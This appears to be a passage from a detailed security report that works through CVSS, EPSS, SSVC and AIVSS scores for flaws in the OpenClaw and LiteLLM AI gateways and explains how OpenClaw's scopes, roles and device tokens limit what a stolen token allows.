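Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵

Base score = 1.08 × (Exploitability + Impact), up to a maximum of 10

In both cases the last step rounds the result up to one decimal place, so 8.71 becomes 8.8. A flaw with no impact scores 0, however easy it is to exploit.

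FIRST's working group sorted real vulnerabilities into low, medium, high and critical, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its scores roughly matched those ratings. The formula's constants therefore have no physical meaning. The group accepted errors of up to 0.5 at the edges of each band, so a combination it considered "high" could score from 6.6 to 9.3. This makes a gap of a few tenths between two flaws' scores weak evidence that one is worse.

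### Working out the two OpenClaw scores

Analysts publish their answers as a vector, a string of abbreviations such as PR:N for "Privileges Required: none". MITRE's vector for CVE-2026-25253 begins with AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R, because the attack works over a network, has low complexity and requires no privileges, but a user has to open a link or a web page. It ends with S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H, because the scope is unchanged and the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability is high.

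Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84

ISS = 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.915

Impact = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87

The sum is 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8, a high score.

The vector for CVE-2026-32922 comes from VulnCheck, the security company that wrote the flaw's CVE record. It begins with AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N. The attacker needs a limited token (PR:L) but no help from a user (UI:N). The rest is S:C/C:H/I:H/A:H, which matches the first flaw's vector except that the scope changes (S:C).

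Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85 = 3.11

Impact = 7.52 × (0.915 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.915 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 6.05

The sum is 9.16. Multiplying it by 1.08 gives 9.89, which rounds up to 9.9, a critical score.

If the second flaw had been scored with scope unchanged, the weight for low privileges would have been 0.62 instead of 0.68. Exploitability would then be 2.84, impact 5.87 and the score 8.8, the same as for the first flaw. The difference between 8.8 and 9.9 comes from the judgement that CVE-2026-32922 lets an attacker do damage beyond the gateway.

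The two flaws would get the same score because CVSS gives the same weight, 0.62, to needing a user's click and needing a limited token. Treating these requirements as equal is a rough approximation. Anyone can send a link to an OpenClaw owner, while few people hold a pairing token for the owner's gateway. But someone who does hold one can attack at any time without waiting for the owner to click.

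The next table shows how the privileges an attacker needs affect the score when everything else is as bad as possible: the attack is simple, works over the network, needs no user involvement, and does high damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

| Rights the attacker needs | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Low | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| High | 7.2 | 9.1 |

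Needing an administrative token lowers the score by 2.6 points if the damage stays within the gateway, but by only 0.9 if it spreads beyond it. Pairing scope falls between "low" and "high" required privileges, since its holder can manage other people's devices but cannot change the gateway's configuration. The choice between the two ratings matters less when the damage spreads, and even "high" would have left CVE-2026-32922 at 9.1.

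### CVSS scope and a token's scope

A CVSS scope covers everything under the control of one security authority, unlike a token's scope, which is a permission. FIRST defines a security authority as a mechanism that sets and enforces access rules, such as an application, an operating system or a sandbox. Scope changes when a flaw in something under one authority harms something under another.

A thief who turns a pairing token into an administrative one changes the token's scope, but this alone does not change the CVSS scope, because the gateway controls both permissions. In CVE-2026-32922, the CVSS scope changes because an administrator could run commands on the nodes, which are separate devices with their own operating systems.

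A database that serves only one application shares that application's scope, even if it has its own accounts and access rules. Reading LiteLLM's table of keys through SQL injection would therefore not count as a scope change by itself.

FIRST's guide leaves some room for argument about whether the flaw's effect on OpenClaw's nodes is a scope change. In one of the guide's examples, a flaw in an authentication manager harms other systems that rely on it, which counts as a scope change. In another, an application already gives its users restricted access to resources outside its scope, and a flaw lets them reach more of those resources. The scope is unchanged in that case because a valid path across the boundary already existed. OpenClaw's gateway has such a path, since its job includes sending commands to nodes. But the nodes also depend on the gateway to decide who may command them, so the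 authentication manager is the closer match. The published score of 9.9 is therefore defensible, though an analyst who preferred the other example would arrive at 8.8.

### Scoring a chain of flaws

If a one-click leak like CVE-2026-25253 had exposed only a pairing token, an attacker could have used CVE-2026-32922 to turn it into an administrative token. A score for either flaw alone would miss part of this attack, because the leak would give the attacker only limited rights and the escalation assumes that the attacker already has a token.

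CVSS rates individual flaws and has no formal metric for chains of them, but FIRST's guide explains how to score one. The analyst combines the least restrictive exploitability metrics with the most serious impact metrics, and lists each flaw and its own score alongside the result. In the guide's example, a remote attacker gains a foothold on a computer through a flaw that requires a user's help, then takes the computer over through a local flaw. The chain's exploitability metrics come from the remote flaw and its impact metrics from the local one. The chain has the same vector as CVE-2026-25253, so it also scores 8.8. On its own, the local flaw scores 7.8 and the remote one 6.3.

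For the hypothetical OpenClaw chain, the same method gives AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:C/C:H/I:H/A:H. The attacker needs no privileges (PR:N) because the first flaw supplies the token, but a user still has to open the link (UI:R).

Exploitability = 2.84, as for the leak

Impact = 6.05, as for the escalation

The sum is 8.88. Multiplying it by 1.08 gives 9.59, which rounds up to 9.6.

The calculation above keeps the first flaw's requirements together, as FIRST's own example does. An analyst could easily misread the instruction to use the least restrictive metrics as a reason to choose the easier value for each metric separately. That would combine "no privileges" from the leak with "no user interaction" from the escalation and give a score of 10.0, but no attacker could carry out that attack because nobody gets the token without a click.

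The chain scores 9.6 and the escalation alone scores 9.9, even though an outsider can carry out the chain and the escalation alone requires a token. The chain scores lower because, with scope changed, needing a low-privileged token has a weight of 0.68 and needing a click has a weight of only 0.62. The difference in scores is within the error that FIRST accepted when it fitted the formula, so it is no reason to treat the chain as less dangerous. The vector is more useful to an operator than the score, because PR:N means that anyone on the internet could start the attack.

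Chaining flaws can also raise the score by removing the need for a token, without requiring any action from a user. In the LiteLLM break-in that Microsoft investigated, the attacker probably used a flaw in Starlette to get past the login check, then exploited a flaw in LiteLLM that normally required a valid key. If the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability is high and scope is unchanged, removing the need for a key raises the score from 8.8 to 9.8.

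### Adjusting a score for threats and local conditions

FIRST stresses that CVSS base scores measure severity, not risk. They don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what a particular gateway can reach. Version 3.1 has optional metrics for both, but most published scores omit them.

The temporal score is the base score multiplied by weights for the available attack code, the available fix and the confidence in the report. For CVE-2026-25253, MITRE's database includes an assessment from 3 February 2026 in which CISA noted proof-of-concept code. Proof-of-concept code has a weight of 0.94, an official fix 0.95 and a confirmed report 1. Multiplying the base score of 8.8 by these weights gives 7.86, which rounds up to 7.9.

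In CVSS 3.1, the Remediation Level metric lowers a flaw's temporal score once a fix is available. This reduction is questionable when the flaw leaks a token, because replacing a copied token is just as urgent after the fix is released. FIRST dropped the metric in version 4.0.

Operators can also change any base metric to fit their own system. For example, if an OpenClaw gateway had no nodes and gave no access to other systems, its operator could set scope to unchanged for CVE-2026-32922, which would lower the score from 9.9 to 8.8. Few gateways would qualify, since most hold credentials for other services.

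The adjustment can also raise a score. A flaw in LiteLLM that only an administrator can exploit might start at 7.2. If the operator has never set a master key and the server treats every caller as an administrator, the required privileges become "none" and the score rises to 9.8. An operator who read only the published score would think the flaw was well short of critical, even though anyone who could connect to the gateway could exploit it.

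### Version 4.0: separate metrics for other systems

Version 3.1 has one set of damage metrics. When scope changes, the analyst enters the damage to the gateway or to the other system, whichever is worse, so the vector does not show where the damage occurs. In version 4.0, FIRST replaced the scope metric with a second set of damage metrics. Three metrics now describe damage to the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, and three describe damage to subsequent systems, meaning anything else the attack harms. An analyst can now record that an attacker takes over a gateway completely but can only read data on its nodes.

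The new version also divides user interaction into passive and active. Interaction is passive if the victim does something ordinary, such as viewing a web page, and active if the victim has to take a deliberate step, such as accepting a warning. The original OpenClaw leak fits the passive category. Since the fix, users have had to confirm before the control page connects to a new gateway, so an attack that tricked a user into confirming would be active.

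Version 4.0 has no single formula like those above. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes how the working group sorted about 15 million possible vectors into 270 classes of similar severity. Experts compared the classes, and the group ranked them using Elo, a method for rating chess players from their results. Five of the group's more than 30 members then marked where they thought critical, high, medium and low should begin, and the group averaged their answers to set the boundaries. It then assigned each class a score within its band.

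A CVSS calculator sorts a flaw's metrics into six groups and gives each group a level, with 0 as the most severe. The combination of levels determines the flaw's class, and a table gives the score for that class. VulnCheck rated both CVE-2026-32922 and CVE-2026-35669, the flaw that made OpenClaw plugins run with administrative rights, and the two can be compared in this way.

| Metric group | CVE-2026-32922 | CVE-2026-35669 |
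|---|---|---|
| Attack vector, privileges and user interaction | 1 | 1 |
| Attack complexity and requirements | 0 | 0 |
| Damage to the vulnerable system | 0 | 0 |
| Damage to subsequent systems | 1 | 2 |
| Known attacks (worst case by default) | 0 | 0 |
| Damage weighted by the operator's needs (worst case by default) | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 9.4 | 8.7 |

Both flaws need a low-privileged token and have a high impact on the gateway. Their vectors differ only in the metrics for subsequent systems, which are all "high" for the pairing-token flaw and all "none" in OSV's *CVE-2026-35669* (2026). Level 0 for subsequent systems applies only to danger to people's safety, which base scores do not include.

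The calculator can also subtract a little from the class score if a flaw is less severe than the worst flaw in its class. Neither flaw gets this deduction, so the difference of 0.7 comes entirely from how the experts ranked the two classes.

A milder version of CVE-2026-32922 shows how the deduction works. If the attacker could read everything on the nodes but not change or disable anything, the vector would stay in the same class but fall to the bottom of its range for subsequent systems. The next class down in that group scores 0.7 less, so the group contributes 0.7. The calculator averages this with zeros from the other four parts (it treats the two groups that involve damage to the vulnerable system as one), which gives 0.14. Subtracting that from 9.4 gives 9.26, or 9.3 after ordinary rounding, so the flaw would still be critical with only one kind of serious damage outside the gateway.

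VulnCheck's different ratings for the two flaws follow their descriptions in NVD. The entry for CVE-2026-32922 mentions running commands on connected nodes, while the entry for CVE-2026-35669 mentions only unauthorised administrative actions. The lower rating for CVE-2026-35669 is reasonable because the flaw's effects depended on the installed plugins. But if a gateway had a plugin that passed commands on to nodes, its operator would have good reason to raise the subsequent-system metrics, which would bring the score to 9.4, the same as for CVE-2026-32922.

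Judging that the flaw affects other systems adds 0.7 points in version 4.0 and 1.1 points in version 3.1, where the score rises from 8.8 to 9.9. In both versions, this moves the flaw from high to critical. A company that patches critical flaws immediately and high ones at the end of the month would therefore fix CVE-2026-32922 weeks before CVE-2026-35669, even though both let someone with a limited token act as an administrator. *CVSS v4 Assessment With SSVC*, from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT/CC, warns that people often misread numerical scores and set poor priorities as a result. Its alternative converts the metric groups directly into a severity label, without a number. This avoids false precision, but the label still depends on whether the flaw is judged to affect other systems.

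## Why ratings of the same flaw differ

CVE-2026-41359 has two different severity scores. The flaw let a client with write scope on an OpenClaw gateway change both Telegram settings and stored scheduled jobs that only an administrator should control. VulnCheck scored it 7.1 out of 10 (high) in the CVE record it published on 23 April 2026. OpenClaw's own advisory, in the copy OSV took on 7 April, had a score of 2.3 (low). The same advisory also had a triage note with a severity rating of medium.

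### One flaw, two scores

Both scores use CVSS 4.0, and their vectors agree on eight of the eleven base metrics. The attack works over a network, has low complexity, and needs a low-privileged token but no help from a user. It does not affect the gateway's availability or damage other systems.

| Metric | VulnCheck's record | OpenClaw's advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Requirements | none | present |
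| Confidentiality of the gateway | low | none |
| Integrity of the gateway | high | low |
| Score | 7.1 (high) | 2.3 (low) |

Attack Requirements measures whether the attack depends on conditions at the target that the attacker does not control. The advisory rates it "present" but does not explain why. The most likely reason is that the gateway must be connected to Telegram.

The choice of Attack Requirements value has the largest effect on the score. An earlier OpenClaw flaw, which let someone with the shared secret claim administrative scope, has the same vector except that Attack Requirements is "none", and OSV lists it at 5.3. Attack Requirements therefore accounts for 3.0 of the 4.8 points between the two scores, and the two damage metrics for the other 1.8.

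Answering "none" would have given a score of 5.3, which is medium and matches the advisory's own triage note. "None" also seems the better answer, because the metric suits conditions such as a race between two processes, which an attacker may lose, while a Telegram connection is an ordinary feature that owners leave on.

The integrity rating is harder to settle. FIRST reserves "high" for a total loss of integrity or for changes with direct and serious consequences. If the flaw let an attacker redirect a scheduled job's messages, the harm would depend on whether the job sent private reports or a weather forecast. Redirecting messages could also expose their contents, which may be why VulnCheck rated the loss of confidentiality as low rather than none.

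GitHub's advisory database labeled the flaw low in April. A later copy at OSV shows that by 8 May the database had replaced the project's vector with VulnCheck's and changed the label to high, although the flaw had not changed. The text still included the maintainers' note that "high is too high".

Wiz's AI-generated page gives a third score, 8.8 under CVSS 3.1, while VulnCheck's record has 7.1 for that version as well. A flaw that requires a limited token and does its damage within the gateway scores 8.8 only if the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability is high for all three. The same page describes the confidentiality impact as limited, so the 8.8 is probably a mistake.

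### Different numbers without a disagreement

CVE-2026-32922, which turned a pairing token into an administrative one, also appears with scores of 10, 9.9 and 9.4. VulnCheck scored it 9.9 under CVSS 3.1 and 9.4 under CVSS 4.0. The project's advisory, which GitLab reproduces, also gives 9.9. NVD displays VulnCheck's 9.4 but had not made its own 4.0 assessment.

Averlon scores the flaw 10 on a page that lists it by advisory number, without giving a vector or CVSS version, and 9.9 on a separate page that lists it by CVE number. Under CVSS 3.1, a 10 would mean that the attacker needed no privileges, which contradicts Averlon's description of the flaw. Averlon may have rounded 9.9 to a whole number.

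The difference between 9.9 and 9.4 therefore comes from the two versions of CVSS, which have no fixed conversion between them. For CVE-2026-59822, which made LiteLLM accept meaningless tokens, INCIBE lists 8.8 under version 4.0 and 8.2 under version 3. For CVE-2026-32922, the newer version gives the lower score.

### What OpenClaw counts as a vulnerability

The dispute over the Telegram flaw reflects different views of what a scope is for. OpenClaw's maintainers treat each gateway as a single trust boundary, so they close reports that assume hostile users are sharing a gateway. They regard an operator reading a colleague's chat history as normal access, because an operator's login covers the whole gateway. By default, an agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can also read and search every other agent's sessions, including other users' transcripts. The maintainers do not consider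 that a vulnerability by itself.

OpenClaw's maintainers accept reports that someone bypassed a check OpenClaw was supposed to make, such as the administrator check missing from the allowlist command. According to GitLab's copy of the advisory on that flaw, the report qualified partly because it neither assumed hostile operators on a shared gateway nor concerned the web interfaces where OpenClaw intentionally gives every operator full access.

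A later advisory, which Corgea reproduces, gives the general rule that operators and installed plugins remain trusted unless they cross a separate boundary, such as an approval, an allowlist or a sandbox. This is consistent with accepting the write-scope reports, but it leaves open how serious it is when an already trusted person crosses such a boundary.

A flaw's score can also depend heavily on the access an attacker starts with. The flaw that let someone with the shared secret claim administrative scope scored 5.3, while the one that let someone with pairing scope approve a device for administration scored 9.4, according to OSV. Both led to administrative scope, but OpenClaw already treats anyone with the shared secret as a trusted operator, so the first attacker gained much less.

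### Arguments for the low score and the high one

The argument for scoring the Telegram flaw low is that CVSS counts only the damage an attack adds. If a write token already lets its holder direct agents that run commands without approval, being able to edit some Telegram settings adds little. Overstating severity is also risky, because OpenClaw publishes so many advisories that an owner who sees "high" on most of them may miss the few about flaws that let a stranger in.

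VulnCheck's record gives no reasons for its score, but there is a good case for rating the broken permission itself. An outside scorer can't know how much the users of each gateway trust one another, but can see that OpenClaw separates write and administrative scopes. An owner could reasonably issue a write token expecting that its holder can't change the configuration. Owners whose users all trust each other can lower the score with CVSS's optional metrics, whereas an owner who relies on the scopes might see a score of 2.3 and postpone the update.

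A similar dispute concerns CVE-2026-59821, which let a LiteLLM administrator run code through a custom guardrail. LiteLLM's advisory gives it a CVSS 4.0 score of 2.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* gives it 7.2 under version 3.1, because the attacker could run any Python code inside the gateway's process and obtain every secret available to it. The different CVSS versions may explain some of the gap, but Red Hat says it rates the flaw as more severe.

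A low score is easier to justify here than for the Telegram flaw, because a LiteLLM administrator can already run programs by registering a tool server. That argument is weaker on a gateway with no master key, where Red Hat warns that LiteLLM could treat strangers as administrators.

### When the limited token has leaked

If a write token leaks, both CVSS scores for the Telegram flaw stay the same, but the argument for discounting the damage weakens because the owner has no reason to trust a thief with the gateway's settings.

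A thief may also gain more from the same flaw than a colleague who expects to keep their access, because a saved change to a Telegram setting or a scheduled job could remain in effect after the stolen token stops working. The flaw is therefore more serious after a leak than its small effect on day-to-day permissions suggests.

If the shared secret leaks instead, the owner's first task is to replace it, because fixing the flaw that let its holder claim administrative scope would remove only part of the danger. Flaws that widen a token's rights matter most when the stolen token is limited, and the outside scorers' approach is the better guide for those flaws. But 7.1 may be too high for the Telegram flaw, because a thief with write scope can do a lot of harm without exploiting it.

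### Predicted and confirmed attacks

Three public sources offer some of the information about attacks that a CVSS base score leaves out.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will observe attacks using a given flaw in the next 30 days. It covers attacks anywhere, not the chance of an attack on a particular gateway. Websites also display the estimate differently. Bitsight, a cyber-risk company, shows 0.87 for CVE-2026-59822, which looks like 87% but means 0.87%. The flaw ranks at the 56th percentile, and a probability of 87% would rank much higher.

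Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree. An analyst answers a few questions, and the answers lead to an action, such as monitoring the flaw or fixing it immediately. CISA publishes its answers to three of the questions:

- **Exploitation:** whether there are known attacks, only a public proof of concept, or neither.
- **Automatable:** whether an attacker could reliably automate the attack against many targets.
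- **Technical impact:** whether the attacker gains total or only partial control of the vulnerable software.

Each organisation then considers how much it depends on the affected system, so two companies can reach different decisions about the same flaw without either being wrong.

The third source is CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. CISA adds a flaw when there is evidence of active exploitation (CISA, 2025), and a binding directive requires US federal agencies to fix it by a set date. Other organisations can choose to follow the same deadlines.

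The three sources give quite different pictures of the main OpenClaw and LiteLLM flaws.

| Measure | CVE-2026-25253 (token leak through a link) | CVE-2026-32922 (pairing token to administrator) | CVE-2026-59822 (LiteLLM accepts any token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| EPSS | 24.4% (October) | 0.54% (June) | 0.8% (November) |
| SSVC: exploitation | proof of concept | none | none |
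| SSVC: automatable | no | no | yes |
| SSVC: technical impact | total | total | partial |
| CISA's exploited list | no listing in NVD's record | no listing in NVD's record | added 2 September |

CVE-2026-32922 has the highest CVSS score of the three flaws but, according to the vulnerability-tracking site Exploit Intel, the lowest EPSS estimate. CVSS measures how severe a flaw is, while EPSS estimates how likely it is to be exploited. An attacker who already has a pairing token can do great damage, but few attackers have one.

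The EPSS estimate for CVE-2026-25253 was higher than those for about 98% of known flaws, according to a database copy of MITRE's record. Detailed public accounts of the attack probably helped raise the estimate. CISA did not consider the attack automatable, presumably because each victim has to open a link or visit a malicious page.

CVE-2026-59822 has the lowest CVSS 3 score of the three flaws but is the only one on CISA's list of exploited flaws. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA added it alongside the Kestra and Starlette flaws that Microsoft linked to its break-in cases. The flaw's SSVC answers gave some indication of the danger. An attacker could automate the attack because it needed neither a valid token nor a victim's help.

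CISA added its SSVC answers to the CVE record on 9 July, the day after the flaw was published, when it knew of no attacks. The 9 July version of the record lists exploitation as "none", but the list has included the flaw since September. Anyone using SSVC therefore needs to check when CISA made the assessment.

EPSS did not catch up either. On 21 November, 80 days after CISA confirmed exploitation, the security company OffSeq still showed an estimate of 0.8%. OffSeq's sensors had recorded no attacks using the flaw, although Wiz's decoys had. A prediction can miss attacks on specialised software, perhaps because few sensors imitate it convincingly. Confirmed exploitation is stronger evidence than a low forecast, so an operator has good reason to follow CISA's list when the two conflict.

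CISA added CVE-2026-59822 to the list 56 days after the flaw was published and gave agencies until 16 September to fix it. An operator who waited for the listing would have left the gateway vulnerable during those 56 days.

CISA found no exploitation of the disputed Telegram flaw and rated its technical impact as partial. That supports the maintainers' view that the flaw is narrow, but it does not justify a score as low as 2.3.

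A leaked or default key often appears in none of these sources, because it has no CVE number. For instance, an operator who kept LiteLLM's example master key would have to check the gateway's configuration to find it.

### A score for AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to measure how an agent's abilities can make an ordinary flaw worse. Version 0.8 starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score and adds points for the agent's autonomy, tools and other characteristics. OWASP tells assessors not to use CVSS 3.1 scores, so they could not start from MITRE's 3.1 score of 8.8 for CVE-2026-25253.

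The assessor rates ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1. If B is the CVSS score and F is the sum of the factors, the calculation is:

Uplift = (10 − B) × (F ÷ 10) × T

AIVSS = (B + Uplift) × M

T is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if neither is known. M is 1 for weak or no mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP's defaults are 0.97 for T and 1 for M.

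CVE-2026-41359 has two CVSS 4.0 scores, so it can show whether AIVSS helps to settle the dispute. For an OpenClaw gateway with default settings, one reasonable set of factors would be:

| Factor | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | Agents can run commands without approval |
| Tools | 1 | Agents can use files, networks and system commands |
| Natural language | 1 | Ordinary messages direct the tools |
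| Context | 0.5 | The available information depends on the connected devices and channels |
| Unpredictability | 1 | A language model chooses the actions |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Transcripts give only a partial account of decisions |
| Memory | 1 | Sessions remain on disk |
| Changing identity | 0.5 | Agents use different credentials for different services |
| Multiple agents | 0.5 | Agents can message one another |
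| Self-modification | 1 | Agents can write and run code |

The sum is 8. With OWASP's defaults, the project's CVSS score of 2.3 gives:

Uplift = (10 − 2.3) × 0.8 × 0.97 = 5.98

AIVSS = 2.3 + 5.98 = 8.28, which rounds to 8.3

The value chosen for T strongly affects the result. Wiz's page reports no public exploit for this flaw, which suggests 0.5, but OWASP recommends 0.97 as the default because AI tools can quickly turn a description into a working attack.

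| Starting score | No known exploit (T = 0.5) | OWASP's default (T = 0.97) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3, OpenClaw's advisory | 5.4 (medium) | 8.3 (high) |
| 7.1, VulnCheck | 8.3 (high) | 9.4 (critical) |

AIVSS narrows the gap between the two ratings from 4.8 points to 2.9 or 1.1 because its formula raises every score towards 10 and raises low scores the most. This does not resolve the disagreement. With the default T, most of the 8.3 comes from the description of OpenClaw's agents and little from the flaw itself.

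This also limits how much the owner of a single gateway can learn from AIVSS. If two flaws have the same T, M and factors, the one with the higher CVSS score always has the higher AIVSS score. The order can change if an assessor counts only the factors relevant to each flaw, as OWASP does in some of its examples, but assessors may also disagree about which factors are relevant.

When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises operators to restrict the agent rather than concentrate on patching. For the Telegram flaw, restricting the agents would reduce what a thief could do with a write token, but operators would still need the update to restore the missing administrator check. The mitigation factor also multiplies the total by 0.67 when a gateway has strong mitigations, so no flaw on such a gateway can score above 6.7, even one that attackers are already using.

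AIVSS can be used to score problems that have no CVE. In one of OWASP's examples, an agent keeps administrative credentials from an earlier session and reuses them. OWASP's CVSS vector for this situation scores 8.7, and the agent's characteristics raise the score to 9.7. A company could score its own leaked master key in the same way.

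## How scopes and roles limit a stolen token

A stolen token does less harm if it carries few rights. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle least privilege, meaning that every program and every user should have only the rights their job requires. OpenClaw applies it through scopes, which limit a connection, and named roles, which limit a person. As of October 2026, scopes and roles give good protection against a thief with a pairing token and partial protection against one with a read or write token. On several interfaces, they give no protection against a thief with the gateway's shared secret.

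### Operators, nodes and their scopes

OpenClaw's gateway separates the functions of operator clients, such as the control page and automated scripts, from those of nodes, so a thief who copies a node's token can't use it to message an agent or edit the configuration. The thief might still pose as the node and send back false results. According to OpenClaw's *Node pairing*, version 2026.3.31 also restricted what a node's reports can trigger, so a node can't use them to reach tools on the gateway's host.

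Scopes apply only to operators. OpenClaw defines ten, some of which include others.

| Scope | What it permits | Other scopes it includes |
|---|---|---|
| read | Viewing status, logs, conversations and diagnostics | sessions.read |
| sessions.read | Viewing conversations the person may see, without general access to the gateway's information | none |
| sessions.write | Starting and continuing the person's own conversations | sessions.read |
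| write | Sending messages, calling tools and relaying ordinary commands to nodes | read, sessions.read, sessions.write, talk |
| admin | Changing the configuration, installing updates and everything else | all |
| pairing | Managing devices and nodes | none |
| approvals | Deciding on commands and plugin actions that await approval | none |
| questions | Answering questions that agents put to people | none |
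| talk | Running voice sessions | none |
| talk.secrets | Reading the voice settings with their secrets | none |

In September, OpenClaw had eight scopes and had not yet added the two for sessions. Someone who only wanted to chat with an agent generally needed write scope, which also let them call tools and send commands to nodes. With the narrower session scopes, an owner can give that person a login that a thief could do much less with.

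If the developers add another scope later, a client will need that exact scope or administrative rights to do what it allows, so an update will not make an old write token more powerful.

### How the request determines the scope

The scope a request needs depends on its contents. Write scope is enough for an ordinary message to an agent, but a message that starts or resets a session through a chat command needs administrative scope. Relaying an ordinary command to a node also takes write scope, but relaying browser control or a request to list the node's folders takes administrative scope. The allowlist flaw, by contrast, let an administrative change through as an ordinary message.

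Approving a node also takes different rights depending on the commands the node offers.

| Commands the node offers | Scopes the approver needs |
|---|---|
| None | pairing |
| Ordinary commands | pairing and write |
| Running system commands, controlling a browser or listing folders | pairing and admin |

Without the rule in the third row, a thief with a pairing token could approve system commands on the owner's computer, and someone with a write token could then run them. The reasoning is the same as for the subset rule, since approving a node's commands gives other people new powers.

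The gateway requires these rights for approval, but using the node afterwards may require fewer. OpenClaw's example is Computer Control, which lets an agent operate a computer. The computer's owner must first enable it on the machine, and someone must then approve it on the gateway. After that, each action needs only write scope. An administrator's earlier decisions can therefore make a stolen write token more dangerous.

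Two more checks can stop the thief. Commands that the developers class as dangerous or privacy-sensitive need an entry in the gateway's configuration, which only an administrator can add. A node also has its own policy for approving system commands, but by default it allows them without anyone's approval.

### Calculating a connection's rights

A connection's rights depend on more than its token when a trusted proxy, the separate server that checks users' identities, stands in front of the gateway. For someone who opens the control page through such a proxy, the gateway combines four sets of scopes:

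1. It starts with D, the scopes an operator has approved for the device. A browser with no device identity contributes none.
2. It adds G, the scopes that the gateway's configuration grants to this verified person.
3. It removes everything outside C, a cap that the proxy can send with the connection. If the proxy sends no cap, this step removes nothing. If the proxy sends an empty one, it removes everything.
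4. It removes everything outside K, the scope ceiling of the person's role, if they have one.

Effective rights = (D ∪ G) ∩ C ∩ K

The gateway counts included scopes in each set, so a write grant under a read-only ceiling leaves read scope instead of nothing.

Suppose an engineer's laptop has the read and approvals scopes, and the configuration grants the engineer the administrative scope by name. The proxy limits the connection to the write and pairing scopes. Her role allows read, write and approvals.

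| Step | Scopes in this set | Rights after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Device (D) | read, approvals | read, approvals |
| Add the personal grant (G) | admin | admin, which includes everything |
| Apply the session cap (C) | write, pairing | write, pairing |
| Apply the role's ceiling (K) | read, write, approvals | write |

She ends up with write scope and the scopes it includes. The cap removed her right to approve commands, and the role removed her right to manage devices. A thief who took over this connection would have the same rights.

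The gateway could apply the cap and the ceiling in either order with the same result. The personal grant could not come last, because its administrative scope would restore everything the cap and the ceiling had removed.

The personal grant lasts only for the connection. According to OpenClaw's *Trusted proxy auth*, the gateway does not write the grant into the device's record, and someone who logs in with just a token or password never receives it. A thief who copied the engineer's device credentials but could not log in as her at the proxy would not get her administrative rights. Giving those rights to the person instead of the laptop therefore limits the damage if the laptop's credentials leak.

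The proxy can also approve new devices automatically, though this is off by default. If an owner turns it on and adds administrative scope to the list of automatic scopes, everyone who can log in at the proxy receives that scope, even if their client requests no particular scopes. OpenClaw's security audit reports this setting as critical.

### What a named role limits

OpenClaw gives two example roles, maintainer and guest. The maintainer has the read, write and approvals scopes and can take part in other people's sessions. The guest has only the two session scopes, can view but not change other people's sessions, and must work in a sandbox. Each role also lists the agents its members can use, and an owner can restrict which models they use.

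An administrator can assign a role directly or link it to a GitHub account before the person first logs in. Anyone without an assignment gets the default role. For a hardened gateway, OpenClaw's developers recommend a default role with no rights. This matches another principle in Saltzer and Schroeder, that a system should refuse access unless someone has given a reason to allow it.

Roles do not follow that principle, because they are off until an owner configures them. Until then, the ceiling in the fourth step does not exist, so nothing ties a person's maximum rights to their job, and the engineer in the example would keep pairing scope. The other limits still apply.

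When an administrator changes someone's role, the gateway closes that person's connections, and they must reconnect under the new role's limits. This would also disconnect a thief using a hijacked session. The gateway also rechecks the role before handing over a newly approved token, in case an administrator lowered it while the request was waiting.

Each guest gets a separate sandbox, and if it fails to start, the gateway does not fall back to running the session on the host. Nobody can remove the sandbox requirement from an existing session, even by changing the guest's role.

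However, the sandbox confines only the session's commands and file tools. Code Mode, another way for agents to run code, runs in the gateway's own process by default. Coding tools such as Claude's command-line program run on the gateway's host and do their own sandboxing. A thief with a guest's login might use either to escape the sandbox, so OpenClaw tells owners to address these exceptions before admitting anyone they would not trust with the host.

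### Why the gateway refuses device tokens when roles are on

A device token normally lets a paired device reconnect without a fresh login. Once an owner turns on roles, the gateway stops issuing reusable tokens to operators who log in with a verified identity. It also rejects any token presented without a verified identity, including tokens it issued earlier.

A device token identifies a device and its scopes, but not a person. Suppose an administrator moves someone from maintainer to guest while their old laptop still holds a token with write scope. If the gateway accepted the token alone, it could not look up the person's role and limit the token's scopes to match, so the laptop would keep write scope. Operators therefore have to log in through the proxy or another service that verifies their identity, such as the private-network service Tailscale.

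This makes a copied operator token useless by itself on a gateway with roles. It also makes automation harder, because a script can no longer rely on a stored token and needs its own identity. Nodes can keep their tokens because role ceilings apply only to operators.

The shared secret also keeps working, although, like a device token, it is not tied to a person. Saltzer and Schroeder use "principal" for the entity that receives rights and is the unit of accountability, and "protection group" for a principal that several people use. Everyone with OpenClaw's shared secret belongs to a single protection group, so the gateway cannot choose a role for any one of them.

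An owner can avoid most of this problem by using a trusted proxy. In that mode, the gateway won't start if it also has a shared token configured, because programs on the same machine could use the token to bypass the proxy. OpenClaw allows a password for internal programs that connect directly, but that password is still a shared secret, so the owner needs a firewall to keep outsiders from reaching the gateway directly.

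### What each token gives a thief

The next table compares four stolen tokens on an up-to-date gateway without named roles. It assumes the thief also copied the device's private key, which most connections require.

| Stolen token | Conversations | Agents and tools | Devices | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | no access | no access | manages the token's own device | no access |
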